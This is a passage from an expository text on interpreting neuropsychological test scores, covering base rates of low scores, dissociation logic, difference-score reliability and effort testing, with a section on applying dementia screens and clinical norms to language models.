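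The arithmetic can reverse a verdict. Cook, Iverson and Karr (2025), in *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*, cite a correlation of .71, in healthy children, between a vocabulary-and-reading score $V$ and a combined score for memory, speed and executive tests. Both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the expected combined score is

$$100 + 0.71 \times (V - 100)$$

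and healthy children scatter around it with a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{1 - 0.71^2}$, or about 10.6. For a girl whose vocabulary and reading score is 130, the formula predicts 121. If she scores 100 after a head injury, the norms put her exactly at the average, yet only about 2% of healthy children with her vocabulary would do so badly. For a classmate with a vocabulary score of 75, the formula predicts 82, so a score of 76 would be unremarkable.

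Cook and colleagues warn that a brain injury can lower vocabulary too, which makes the estimate too low. If a teenager's vocabulary score is 109 a month after an injury, the clinician may reasonably assume that her earlier level was 110 or more and compare her with the above-average group. Vocabulary also underestimates people who are still learning English and people with dyslexia, whose reading has always been weaker than their reasoning. Mistridis and colleagues instead used years of education, a cruder guide but one that illness can't reduce.

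A low score looks the same whether the person lost the ability or never had it. Some healthy people have always been near the bottom of the range on a particular ability and will be again at the next test. Cook and colleagues call a longstanding low point a weakness and reserve "impairment" for an acquired one. To tell the two apart, a clinician needs evidence from outside the test session, such as school reports or old test results. The accountant ran a payroll for years without losing track of her sums, which is a good reason to think that she has lost an ability she once had.

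### Low scores among healthy people

A score at the 9th percentile is fairly rare on any one test, but clinicians give many tests. If a healthy person takes five independent tests, the chance of getting through all of them without such a score is 0.91⁵, so the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.91^5 \approx 0.38$$

Cook and colleagues counted how often this happens. They used the norms of the NIH Toolbox, a short battery of tests given on a tablet, and kept 1,269 children aged 7 to 17 who had no condition likely to affect their thinking. The five tests covered working memory, memory for picture sequences, processing speed, inhibition and switching.

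| Cut-off for a low score | One or more, if tests were independent | One or more, observed | Two or more, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 76% | 62.4% | 33.0% |
| 16th percentile | 58% | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| 9th percentile | 38% | 29.1% | 6.8% |
| 5th percentile | 23% | 15.9% | 2.4% |
| 2nd percentile | 10% | 7.1% | 0.6% |

The observed figures are lower mainly because the tests correlate. A child who does well on one tends to do well on the others, so the low scores cluster in fewer children. Leaving out children with medical or learning problems also lowered the figures a little.

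The 16th percentile is one standard deviation below the mean, the mildest score that the DSM-5 psychiatric manual accepts as a sign of mild neurocognitive disorder. The manual requires more than a test score for the diagnosis, but a researcher who used only the score would diagnose 45.1% of these healthy children, or 47.1% with norms that also adjust for gender, ethnicity and the mother's education.

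Clinicians can limit false alarms by requiring more low scores when the cut-off is lenient. Mistridis and colleagues worked out such rules from 1,081 healthy older people with ten scores each. About 10% of them had at least one score at or below the 1st percentile, about 10% had at least three at or below the 7th, and about 10% had at least five at or below the 16th. A clinician who accepts a 10% false-alarm rate can use any of these three criteria.

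Low scores are also stronger evidence of a deficit when they fall within one ability. In *Cognitive Impairment in Late-Life Depression*, Masse, Vandel and colleagues (2021) used the 5th percentile as the cut-off for a low score. Among 352 healthy older people, 16.5% had at least one low executive score, but 4.6% had two, compared with 48.1% of patients with depression and 50% of those with mild Alzheimer's disease. Two low executive scores therefore suggested a problem but didn't help to distinguish between the two illnesses. Verbal memory scores did help, since 76.1% of the Alzheimer's patients had three or more low ones, compared with 5.9% of the depressed patients.

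An evaluator has to choose the rule for what counts as a deficit before seeing the scores. Cook and colleagues list three score patterns that occur in 5.6%, 4.3% and 6.9% of healthy children with slightly below-average vocabulary. A clinician who tries all three and reports whichever fits will flag 11.1% of these children.

Loose definitions of impairment can inflate estimates of how common it is, as research on head injury shows. A 2017 review of 45 studies concluded that about half of people with a single mild head injury had lasting cognitive impairment. Iverson, Karr and colleagues (2019), in *Results of scoping review do not support mild traumatic brain injury*, re-examined the studies and found that the review had counted every injured person in a study as impaired if the injured group differed significantly from controls on even one test. One of the 45 studies defined impairment as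 a score at or below the 30th percentile on any of three measures. This definition labelled 96% of the children with a head injury as impaired, and also 85% of the comparison children, who had other injuries.

### Testing the whole profile at once

Counting low scores throws away information, because it ignores how far below the line each one is and how the tests usually go together. Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues instead make a single comparison between the patient's whole profile and the norm group. With $p$ tests and $n$ healthy people, the statistic is

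$$T^2 = \frac{n}{n+1} \cdot \frac{n-p}{(n-1)p}\,(\bar{y}-x)'\,C^{-1}(\bar{y}-x)$$

where $x$ is the list of the patient's scores, $\bar{y}$ the list of averages, and $C$ the covariance matrix, which contains the spread of each test and the degree to which each pair varies together. The researcher looks up the result in the F-distribution with $p$ and $n-p$ degrees of freedom. With one test, the formula reduces to the square of Crawford and Howell's $t$. Because there is only one comparison, there is no build-up of false alarms to correct.

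A patient might score 118 for language and 82 for memory, neither of which is abnormal alone. If the two tests were uncorrelated in healthy people, about 24% of healthy people would have a profile at least this unusual. If the tests correlated at .7, people with good language would usually have good memory too, and only 0.8% of healthy people would have a profile at least this unusual.

By the same method, the accountant's profile of 104, 101, 94 and 76 is not very unusual. If the four Wechsler indexes correlate at about .5 with one another, roughly a third of healthy people have profiles at least as unusual as hers. Counting low scores makes her profile look only somewhat rarer. Cook and colleagues cite a figure from the children's version of the Wechsler scale, which also has four indexes, showing that 14.6% of the norm group had at least one index at or below the 5th percentile. If the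 clinician had tested the accountant without any suspicion and picked out the lowest score, it would have been weak evidence. But the accountant had complained of losing figures in the middle of a calculation, which gave the clinician a better reason to take the low score seriously, because the 5% rate applies to a single score chosen in advance.

### A dementia screening test for chatbots

In December 2024, the medical journal BMJ published *Age against the machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024) in its Christmas issue, which often carries light-hearted research. The study applied human norms directly to language models by giving five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a set of short tasks that doctors use to spot early dementia, mostly in older adults. The maximum score is 30, and 26 or more generally counts as normal. Only ChatGPT 4o reached 26, according to BMJ Group's *Almost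 all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*.

| Model | Total (30) | Trail Making (1) | Cube copying (1) | Clock drawing (3) | Delayed recall (5) | Time and place (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 26 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

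All five models got full marks for repeating digits forwards and backwards. Dayan and colleagues concluded that almost all of them showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tended to do worse. They said they meant these terms only as metaphors and didn't think computer programs could have a neurodegenerative disease.

Even on the test's own terms, the diagnosis of ChatGPT 4 and Claude depends on a single point, since each scored 25 and needed 26 to pass. Both lost two points for orientation because they didn't name the place and city they were in. That is a worrying sign in a patient, but a chatbot has no senses to tell it where it is, and it may be running in several data centres at once. Either of those points would have been enough for a pass. Claude also lost a point on the Trail Making task because it described the correct path in words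 but failed to draw it, and that point would have been enough too.

The models in the study are now two years old. *Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models*, a later preprint, covers newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It administers the Montreal test and two other dementia screens three times each. Repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day, so a one-point margin may disappear when the test is repeated.

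### Four reference groups for a model

An evaluator who applies the cut-off of 26 is comparing a chatbot with people. The evaluator could also compare it with experts, other models or its own earlier version, and each comparison supports a different conclusion.

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compared three models that process images with healthy adults on 51 tests from six batteries. The models were good at recognising ordinary objects but had trouble with more basic features of vision, to a degree "that would be considered clinically significant in humans". The comparison is useful because it shows that a model that can name everything in a photograph may be unable to tell which object is in front. But a low score doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a patient. A patient's low score suggests that something has gone wrong,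 because she belongs to the population that supplied the norms and would probably have scored like the rest of it if she were well. The models don't belong to that population, so their low scores are evidence that they differ from people, not that they are damaged.

Comparing a model with experts is relevant to whether it can do their job. Dayan and colleagues argued that their results challenged the assumption that AI would soon replace doctors. However, the study didn't compare the models with doctors, and drawing a clock is not part of diagnosing a patient. They also cite research in which language models outscored neurologists on the neurology board examination. That comparison is closer to the question, although taking an examination is still different from treating patients. Scoring below experts isn't enough to show that a model has a deficit, since nearly all healthy people would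 score below them too.

Other models are the natural reference group for finding out what is peculiar to one model. With the other four chatbots as controls, Gemini 1.0's total of 16 compares with a mean of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Crawford and Howell's formula gives

$$t = \frac{16 - 24.5}{1.73 \times \sqrt{5/4}} \approx -4.4$$

With three degrees of freedom, about 1% of comparable models would score lower than Gemini 1.0. But Gemini 1.0 was singled out only after its score turned out to be the lowest of five, so a fairer figure is up to about 5%. ChatGPT 4 and Claude scored above the average of the other models, even though they counted as impaired under the human cut-off.

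The reference group also changes which tasks look weak. All five models failed Trail Making, so none has a deficit on it relative to the others, even though nearly all healthy adults might pass. The two Gemini models' zero for delayed recall does stand out, since the other three recalled all five words. Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast among newer models on a spatial working-memory test, in which the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 0.96 out of 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.2 and 0.27. Calling this a "working-memory deficit" would still be premature. In one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged fewer than two repeated guesses per game but 39 in a category called "no-box", so most of its errors apparently didn't come from forgetting where it had already looked.

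Models are hard to use as controls, however, because companies build successive versions with similar data and methods. The five chatbots come from only three companies, so they are not five independent samples. Adding ten more versions of ChatGPT would increase $n$ and make the result look more certain, but the evaluator would learn little about models in general.

Only a comparison with an earlier version can show that a model has lost an ability. Gemini 1.5 scored six points higher than the earlier Gemini 1.0, which is an improvement, though Dayan and colleagues jokingly suggested that the gap showed "rapidly progressing dementia". A released model doesn't get worse when its developer releases a better one, and a study that tests several versions once each can't measure decline in any of them. A model would have lost an ability if its developer retrained it and the new version failed tasks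 that the old one passed. Comparing the two versions would then be like comparing a patient's test results before and after an injury, and the evaluator wouldn't need to estimate the earlier level from a vocabulary score.

To compare two versions of a model, the evaluator needs both unchanged. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, which gave Italian-language tests of frontal-lobe function to GPT, Claude and Llama models, notes that ongoing revisions would probably reduce the errors it found. Only a "frozen" model would allow an exact repetition of the tests. If the maker updates a model without notice, a changed score might come from the update or from chance.

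### False deficits from a long list of tests

Evaluators often run dozens of tests on a model and report the lowest scores as weaknesses. Like clinicians searching through a long battery, they can mistake chance low scores for deficits. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly across 40 abilities, so that it has no relative weakness, and each ability is tested with 25 questions. By chance, it will get 16 or fewer right (64% or less) on about 4.7% of the tests. The evaluator should therefore expect about two "deficits" among the 40, and has an 85% chance of finding at least one. Across ten such models, the expected number is about 19. If someone then looks for an explanation of each, some of the explanations will probably sound convincing.

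The image-processing models took 51 tests. If healthy people's scores on these tests were independent, 93% of people would have at least one score below the 5th percentile, but the average person would have only two or three. Chance therefore doesn't account for the models' widespread failures, which were concentrated in basic vision. A claim based on only the two or three worst of the 51 tests would be harder to defend.

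The whole-profile comparison is hard to apply to models because it needs more controls than tests. With 40 tests and 20 comparison models, $n-p$ is negative and the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the statistic can't be computed. Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues faced a related shortage of data when assessing patients, and pooled healthy controls from many studies that had each used only some of the tests. Evaluators could pool published model results in a similar way, though they would still need to account for similarities between related models.

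A safeguard that takes less work is to treat low scores in the first round as provisional and repeat those tests with new questions. In the example, a model with no real weakness on a test would score 64% or lower twice in a row only about 0.2% of the time. Retesting guards against bad luck, but not against a fault that both sets of questions share. If both sets require the model to draw with typed characters, it may fail both for a reason unrelated to the ability the test is named after.

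## What a pattern of high and low scores can prove

The accountant's clinician relied on both the 76 and the average scores, which made a general decline unlikely. When someone is impaired on one task but performs normally or much better on another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a dissociation. Some of the best-known claims about human memory depend on dissociations in a few patients. Psychologists have argued for decades over what else could produce this pattern.

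### Two patients with opposite memory problems

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of the inner temporal lobes on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. The operation reduced the seizures but left Molaison (H.M.) with lasting amnesia. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, he could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds but could no longer store it in long-term memory. Martin Davies's *Double Dissociation* reports that his digit span was normal, at six digits forward and five backward. William Scoville and Brenda Milner, who described the case in 1957, gave his IQ as 112 and his "memory quotient" as 67, on a scale where the average is 100. Digit span counts toward the quotient, so it probably understates how bad his long-term memory was.

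K.F. had the opposite problem. He fractured the back left part of his skull in a motorcycle accident at 17 and was unconscious for ten weeks. Warrington and Shallice tested him eleven years later and reported the results in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (1969). His digit span was two, and sometimes fell to one or none. But his memory for everyday events was good, and he learned new material about as well as healthy people. On a standard test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, against an average of 15.7 and a standard deviation of 2.8 for people in their twenties. He needed seven attempts to learn a list of ten words, while healthy people needed nine on average. Two months later he could still recall seven of the ten.

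A man who can't repeat three digits might be hard of hearing or have trouble speaking, so Warrington and Shallice tested both explanations. They read K.F. lists of 20 digits at one per second and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He tapped all 20 times it came up, with one false alarm in 60. To take speech out of the task, they let him answer by pointing to printed digits. They also showed him the digits instead of reading them aloud. The table shows how many of 20 strings he got completely right.

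| Digits in the string | Heard, repeated aloud | Heard, answered by pointing | Seen, repeated aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

K.F. did no better on longer strings of digits when he pointed instead of speaking, so speaking was not the main obstacle. He did better when he saw the digits. Warrington and Shallice concluded that he had lost most of his short-term memory for spoken material and that he might have a separate visual store.

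According to the leading theory of the 1960s, information had to pass through a short-term store to reach long-term memory. H.M. fitted that theory, since his surgery could have removed the later stage and spared the earlier one, but K.F. did not. Davies recounts that when Elizabeth Warrington first described K.F.'s memory to Tim Shallice, Shallice told her it was "theoretically impossible". Together, the two patients led psychologists to models in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the store that digit span depends on.

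Baddeley and Hitch (1974) called K.F.'s case the "most devastating evidence" against the view that the short-term store serves as the working memory for other thinking. K.F. had a span of two, which on that view should have left him helpless at most mental tasks, but he scored 113 on the non-verbal half of an IQ test. He was not a perfectly pure case, since his verbal IQ was only 79 and he spelled at the level of a six-year-old.

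Critics have asked whether any patient has a deficit in verbal short-term memory alone. *The phonological store of working memory* counts about 20 reported cases up to 2019. It argues that these patients perform much like healthy people who have to keep saying an irrelevant word while memorising, which would suggest a problem with silent speech rather than with a memory store. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* reports nine new patients who failed three verbal short-term memory tasks but did not score as impaired on tests of naming pictures, hearing, understanding words and repeating single words. These patients make it harder to dismiss K.F. as an exception or to blame an undetected language problem. They don't settle whether the damage is to a store or to the process that refreshes it.

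### When one task is simply harder

H.M.'s scores would have proved much less without K.F.'s. Remembering a story an hour later may just be harder than repeating six digits, and an injury that reduces some general capacity will affect hard tasks first. Davies quotes Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate system for each.

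In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed the double dissociation as a way to rule out task difficulty as the explanation. It requires two patients, each impaired on the task that the other does well. If long-term learning were only a harder version of digit span, K.F. should have lost it before his digit span.

Shallice later showed that a careless version of this argument fails. Suppose that two tasks draw on the same capacity, but that performance falls off differently as the capacity shrinks. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, work through a case with two patients, one with 75% of the capacity left and the other with 30%. On a "steady" task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On a "resilient" task, people lose almost nothing until about 30% of the capacity is gone, and then performance drops sharply.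 With illustrative scores for the resilient task, the result looks like this:

| Patient | Capacity left | Steady task | Resilient task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 75% | 75 | 98 |
| Severe damage | 30% | 30 | 10 |

The mildly damaged patient scores higher on the resilient task than on the steady one, and the severely damaged patient shows the reverse. A researcher who compared each patient's two scores would report a double dissociation, although the patients differ only in how much of one capacity they have lost. Comparing them with healthy controls would not expose the mistake if the controls scored close to 100% on both tasks, because such scores don't show how performance declines. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend a large reference group of patients.

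But the mildly damaged patient does better than the other on both tasks. Shallice therefore required each patient to do significantly better than the other on one of the tasks. Differing amounts of a single capacity can't produce this crossover if having more of it never makes anyone worse at either task. H.M. and K.F. meet the requirement because H.M. had a much longer span and K.F. learned much better. Models and people also cross over in the digit-span results of Hou and colleagues, where models were better at repeating nine digits and people were better at reversing three, so the two groups differ in more than the amount of one capacity.

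Even a crossover doesn't prove that each task has its own system. Davies describes two tasks that use the same two components, but one relies more on the first component and the other more on the second. Partial damage to one component or the other would then produce opposite patterns. In Shallice's own example, two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field show a perfect double dissociation between seeing at 9 degrees from the centre and seeing at 15, but both positions belong to one continuous visual map. Simulated damage has also produced double dissociations in artificial neural networks that have no separate modules.

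Davies concludes that a double dissociation is evidence in the ordinary scientific sense. It favours the theory that explains it best, and a better explanation may turn up later. The argument also assumes that H.M. and K.F. had the same kind of memory system before their injuries, which the patients' results can't confirm. The assumption is plausible for two people, but an evaluator comparing two language models with different designs would have to argue for it.

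### One process with opposite effects

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, raised two objections to the whole method. First, it assumes "selective influence", meaning that an injury or an experimental condition affects only one process, and most psychologists no longer believe this. Second, a single process can produce even a double dissociation.

The Stroop test shows how that could happen, since someone who can hardly read has little to suppress when naming the ink color of a conflicting word. Suppose Anna reads 120 words a minute and makes ten errors when naming ink colors, while Ben reads 60 words a minute and makes three. Each beats the other on one task, as Shallice requires, but both differences could come from reading skill alone. Shallice's argument doesn't apply here because more reading skill makes people worse at naming the ink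 colors.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking instead for a "reversed association", in which scores on two tasks change in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Suppose Carl reads 90 words a minute and makes 15 errors, so he is worse than Anna at both tasks. If errors depended only on reading skill, and always rose with it, Carl should have made between three and ten. Something else, such as weak inhibition, must be affecting him.

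Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, accept that a reversed association rules out a single process if each task depends on the process in one consistent direction. They dispute Dunn and Kirsner's further claim that the two processes must be independent of each other. In their counterexample, performance is the sum of two processes, $p_1 + p_2$, but the second gets worse as the first gets better, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$. Performance is then

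$$p_1 - p_1^2$$

which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and falls after that. If a second task simply improves with $p_1$, the two tasks move together at low values and in opposite directions at high ones. There are two processes, but anyone who knows the level of one can work out the other. Kadlec and van Rooij also show that when more of every process helps with every task, and the processes rise and fall together, an ordinary crossover is enough to reject a single process. Whether the simpler test is adequate therefore depends on whether an ability can ever get in the way, as reading does in the Stroop test.

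A stricter test can eliminate many published dissociations. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, re-examined studies of healthy people cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning, one fast and intuitive and one slow and deliberate. In one study, time pressure made people judge conclusions more by believability and less by logical validity. Stephens and colleagues used state-trace analysis, which plots each condition's average result on one task against its average result on the other. If all the points lie close to a single rising curve, one underlying variable can account for them, even if a conventional analysis strongly suggests two.

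Stephens and colleagues ran 16 such tests on the reasoning studies, but they had to assume how much the participants' scores varied because most of the original papers didn't report it. Six tests gave significant evidence of more than one variable with the lowest figure they tried, and none did with the two higher ones.

Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis is misinterpreted and misapplied*, replied that these results do not support either one system or several, and that the method made the conclusion inevitable. The objection is reasonable, because failing to reject a single curve does not show that there is only one process, especially when the data are noisy. But the reanalysis does show that these dissociations were weaker evidence for two processes than those who cited them had thought.

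### Testing the gap in one person

Clinicians usually have only one patient, with no comparison case such as K.F. By convention, a patient shows a dissociation if her score is impaired on one task and within normal limits on the other. These criteria can be met by two nearly identical scores that fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, such as 77 and 78 when the cut-off is 77.5.

People often fall below the cut-off on only one of two tests by chance. If the tests were uncorrelated and the cut-off were the 5th percentile, 9.5% of healthy people would do so. The error is more common among patients with the same deficit on both tasks. If a patient's true level is exactly at the cut-off on each task, measurement error is as likely to push each score above it as below it, and half of such patients will appear to have a dissociation.

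John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite therefore require a test of the difference itself. Their criteria for a classical dissociation are:

- The patient's score on one task is significantly below the controls' scores.
- Her score on the other task is not.
- The difference between her two standardised scores is significantly unusual compared with the same difference in controls.

If a patient is impaired on both tasks but the difference between her scores is still significantly unusual, Crawford and Garthwaite call it a strong dissociation. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* simulated healthy controls and found that the conventional criteria wrongly classified many of them as having a dissociation, while Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria rarely did.

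With large norm groups, the test of the difference is simple. If $z_X$ and $z_Y$ are the standardised scores and $r_{XY}$ is the correlation between the tests in healthy people, the clinician calculates

$$z_D = \frac{z_X - z_Y}{\sqrt{2 - 2r_{XY}}}$$

and looks up the result on the normal curve. When there are only a few controls, Crawford and Garthwaite's version makes a further allowance for uncertainty about their averages, spreads and correlation, much as Crawford and Howell's formula does for a single score.

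Large gaps between a person's scores on two tests are rarer when the tests correlate more closely. Bates and colleagues studied pairs of tests whose scores in patients correlated at .21 to .84. About 2% of people would have a gap of 20 or more index points in either direction at a correlation of .84, compared with about 29% at .21. Bates and colleagues found that researchers who ignore the correlation may miss many real dissociations, particularly between closely related tests.

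The accountant is a borderline case. Her working-memory index of 76 is 28 points below her verbal index of 104. If the two correlate at .5, $z_D$ is about 1.9, and 6% of healthy people have a gap at least that large in either direction. About 3% have one in the direction the clinician would expect from her complaint. The low score is also marginal, since about 5.5% of healthy people score below 76. A researcher could not present her as a clear dissociation on these figures alone. The clinician can still diagnose a deficit because the scan, the complaint and her work history are evidence too.

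### How reliable a difference is

A gap can also be unusual because one of the scores was wrong. Like the Stroop costs that Hedge and colleagues measured, the gap between two test scores is usually less reliable than either score. If $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are the reliabilities of the tests, the reliability of the difference between their standardised scores is

$$r_D = \frac{\frac{r_{XX} + r_{YY}}{2} - r_{XY}}{1 - r_{XY}}$$

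Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the difference between the two scores has a variance of $2 - 2r_{XY}$. Measurement error contributes $(1 - r_{XX}) + (1 - r_{YY})$ of that. Subtracting the error variance from the total variance and dividing the result by the total gives the formula.

Suppose two tests have reliabilities of .90 and .85 and correlate at .70. Their average reliability is .875, so the difference between their scores has a reliability of (.875 − .70)/(1 − .70), or about .58. That is well below the .8 often expected for clinical use, although both tests meet that standard. Most of what the tests measure reliably is shared, and subtraction removes it. If they correlated at .30, the reliability of the difference would be .82.

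On an index scale, the measurement error of the difference in this example has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Error alone would produce a gap of at least 15 points less than 5% of the time, so a clinician could reasonably call such a gap real. But the gaps that healthy people show on these two tests have a standard deviation of 11.6 points, and about 20% of healthy people have a gap of 15 or more, so a real gap can still be ordinary. A clinician who reports only that two scores "differ significantly" may mean that the gap is larger than measurement error, which isn't enough to suggest an injury.

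### General weakness that looks specific

Comparing groups of patients averages out much of the random error in individual scores, but it raises another problem. People with schizophrenia score lower than healthy people on nearly every cognitive test, on average by about one standard deviation. Researchers want to know whether some ability, such as working memory, is impaired beyond this general weakness. For a long time, they gave both groups two tests and concluded that patients had a specific deficit in the ability measured by the test with the larger gap.

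The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman explained in 1973 why a larger deficit on one test than on another doesn't prove a specific weakness. Some tests separate strong performers from weak ones better than others do. Suppose that patients are one standard deviation below healthy people in general ability and have no other problem. The groups will differ by 0.9 standard deviations on a test that correlates at .9 with general ability, but by only 0.5 on a test that correlates at .5. If the first is a working-memory test and the second a vocabulary test, the patients will appear to have a specific working-memory deficit.

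Difficulty has a similar effect. On a standard logistic model of test performance, a loss of ability that lowers patients' scores from 50% to 27% on a hard test lowers them from 95% to 87% on an easy one. That is a drop of 23 percentage points on the hard test and 8 on the easy one, which could be mistaken for a specific weakness. Researchers could make the same mistake when comparing a small language model with a large one. A larger sample doesn't help in either case, because it only makes the estimate of the misleading gap more precise.

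The Chapmans recommended matching the two tests before comparing the groups, by choosing items so that both tests have the same average score, spread and reliability among healthy people. If patients then do much worse on one of them, general weakness is a less likely explanation. But matching can change what a test measures. For example, a researcher might make recognising words as hard as recalling them by adding wrong answers that closely resemble the right ones, but patients would then also need to make fine distinctions between words. Tests matched in healthy people may also not be matched at the lower scores typical of patients.

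Other researchers use healthy people's scores to work out how to predict a patient's score on the task of interest from their score on a control task, then look for patients who score below the prediction. This accounts for the correlation between the tasks. But an unreliable control task captures only part of a patient's general weakness, and the rest can still be mistaken for a specific deficit.

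A third approach is to design a task on which the specific deficit should help. Jonathan Cohen, Deanna Barch and colleagues used one in which letters appear one at a time and the person presses a target button for X only if the letter before it was A. Most trials are A followed by X, so healthy people who see an A get ready to press, and they sometimes press by mistake when another letter follows. Someone who loses track of the A should make that mistake less often, but should wrongly press more often when X follows some other letter. A general weakness would increase both kinds of error, whereas a specific problem with keeping the earlier letter in mind should increase only the second. The group reported that people with schizophrenia made more errors of the second kind but not the first.

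Relatively good performance on trials where a specific deficit should help is more convincing evidence of that deficit than a difference between two test scores, because patients who are merely weaker at everything wouldn't be expected to do relatively well on those trials. However, most clinical tests don't come with a theory precise enough to predict where a deficit would be an advantage.

### The dispute over subtest profiles

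Psychologists who test children have argued about the same problem for decades. An intelligence test such as the Wechsler scale for children has ten or more subtests, and many psychologists used to interpret the "scatter" among the scores. They subtracted the child's own average from each score and treated the high and low results as strengths and weaknesses. If a child scored low on digit span and arithmetic, the psychologist might report poor attention and make a recommendation for teaching.

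Healthy children often score much higher on some subtests than on others. In 1976 Alan Kaufman reported that the average gap between a healthy child's best and worst subtests was about seven points, on a scale with a standard deviation of three. Chance alone would produce roughly this gap. If ten subtests correlate at .4 with one another, the expected gap is 7.2 points.

Paul McDermott, John Fantuzzo and Joseph Glutting advised psychologists in 1990 to "just say no" to subtest analysis. They argued that subtracting a child's average removes general ability, which is the most reliable part of the test and the best predictor of school achievement. The remaining differences are less stable and predict little. Marley Watkins and Gary Canivez tested this stability in 2004, using 579 students whom schools had assessed twice for special education, about three years apart. The strengths and weaknesses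 found in the two assessments matched about as often as chance would predict, so advice based on the first profile would often have contradicted advice based on the second.

Clinicians who defend profiles reply that nobody should base a diagnosis on scatter alone. Kaufman had always presented a profile as a source of hypotheses, which the psychologist has to check against the child's history, classroom behaviour and other tests. James Hale and Catherine Fiorello developed this into a procedure they call cognitive hypothesis testing, in which the psychologist forms a hypothesis from the first test, then gives further tests chosen to confirm or refute it. Defenders of profiles also object that an overall IQ may describe a child poorly when her abilities are very uneven, and that studies of large groups can hide the few children whose profiles are meaningful.

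Both sides have shifted since the 1970s. Kaufman and others came to prefer comparing index scores, which combine several subtests, because differences between them are more reliable. By the reliability formula, the difference between two subtests with reliabilities of .80 and a correlation of .60 has a reliability of only .50, while the difference between two indexes with reliabilities of .92 and a correlation of .50 has a reliability of .84. The critics' remaining worry is that a psychologist who looks for support will usually find some, particularly in a long file. The defence is strongest when the psychologist states in advance what result would count against the hypothesis, rather than searching the file afterwards for anything that fits.

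On this view, the accountant's clinician had fairly good reason to interpret an index that matched an earlier complaint. Her comparison of repeating digits with reordering them is less reliable than the index because the two tasks are short and correlate with each other, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

### A checklist for a claimed dissociation

Anyone who claims that a test-taker is impaired at one thing but not another should be able to answer yes to these questions, whether the test-taker is a patient, a group of patients or a language model.

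1. Did the evaluator choose the two tasks, the comparison group and the cut-off before seeing the scores?
2. Is the low score low compared with that group, allowing for the group's size?
3. Is the gap between the two scores larger than measurement error, and also rare in the comparison group?
4. Are the tasks similar in difficulty and equally good at separating strong performers from weak ones? If not, does some other result rule out a general weakness?
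5. Does the gap reappear with new questions, and with different tasks meant to measure the same two abilities?
6. If the claim is that the two abilities are separate, does a comparable test-taker show the opposite pattern, with each doing better than the other on one task?
7. Has the evaluator considered whether one process could help with one task and interfere with the other?

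## Ruling out other reasons for a low score

A pattern of scores can meet every item on that checklist without being caused by a working-memory deficit. If the accountant had thought she was meant to sort the digits from largest to smallest, she would have repeated digits normally but failed the sorting task at both the first test and the retest. The clinician has to rule out explanations like this before she attributes a low score to an impaired ability.

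### Hearing, language, tiredness and mood

Iverson and colleagues list several ordinary reasons for a low score, including lapses of attention, distraction, half-understood instructions and a lack of enthusiasm for the testing. Depression and anxiety can also lower scores, with or without a head injury, but only 21 of the 44 head-injury studies that Iverson and colleagues checked had assessed emotional symptoms.

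Most of the clinician's checks are simple. She makes sure that the patient is wearing any glasses or hearing aid they need. If she doubts the patient's hearing, she can show the digits instead of reading them aloud, as Warrington and Shallice did with K.F. She uses practice items to check that the patient has understood the task, and explains it again if they haven't. She plans breaks to limit tiredness and looks for scores that decline over the session. She assesses mood in the interview and with a questionnaire.

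Language is harder to rule out as the reason for a low score. A translated test may be easier or harder than the original, and norms from native speakers may not suit someone who learned the language as an adult. The clinician needs a test and norms in the patient's own language, and these may not exist.

One of these factors often explains part of a low score. The accountant may be sleeping badly and also have a working-memory deficit. The clinician then has to judge whether bad sleep could plausibly lower one index to the 5th percentile without affecting the other three.

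### Tests of effort

Some patients don't try, and some fail on purpose, for example because they are claiming compensation. Clinicians check for this with performance validity tests, which look harder than they are.

The Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM) is a stand-alone example. As *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes it, the patient looks at 50 line drawings, then sees each one next to a new drawing and picks the one she saw before. The examiner tells her each time whether she was right, then repeats the procedure. People who fake a memory problem tend to get too many wrong because they don't realise how easy the task is for patients with genuine problems. The usual cut-off is fewer than 45 correct. *Non-credible symptom report in the clinical evaluation of adult ADHD* reports a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 93% at that cut-off, so the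 test misses 44% of those who underperform and wrongly flags 7% of those who don't.

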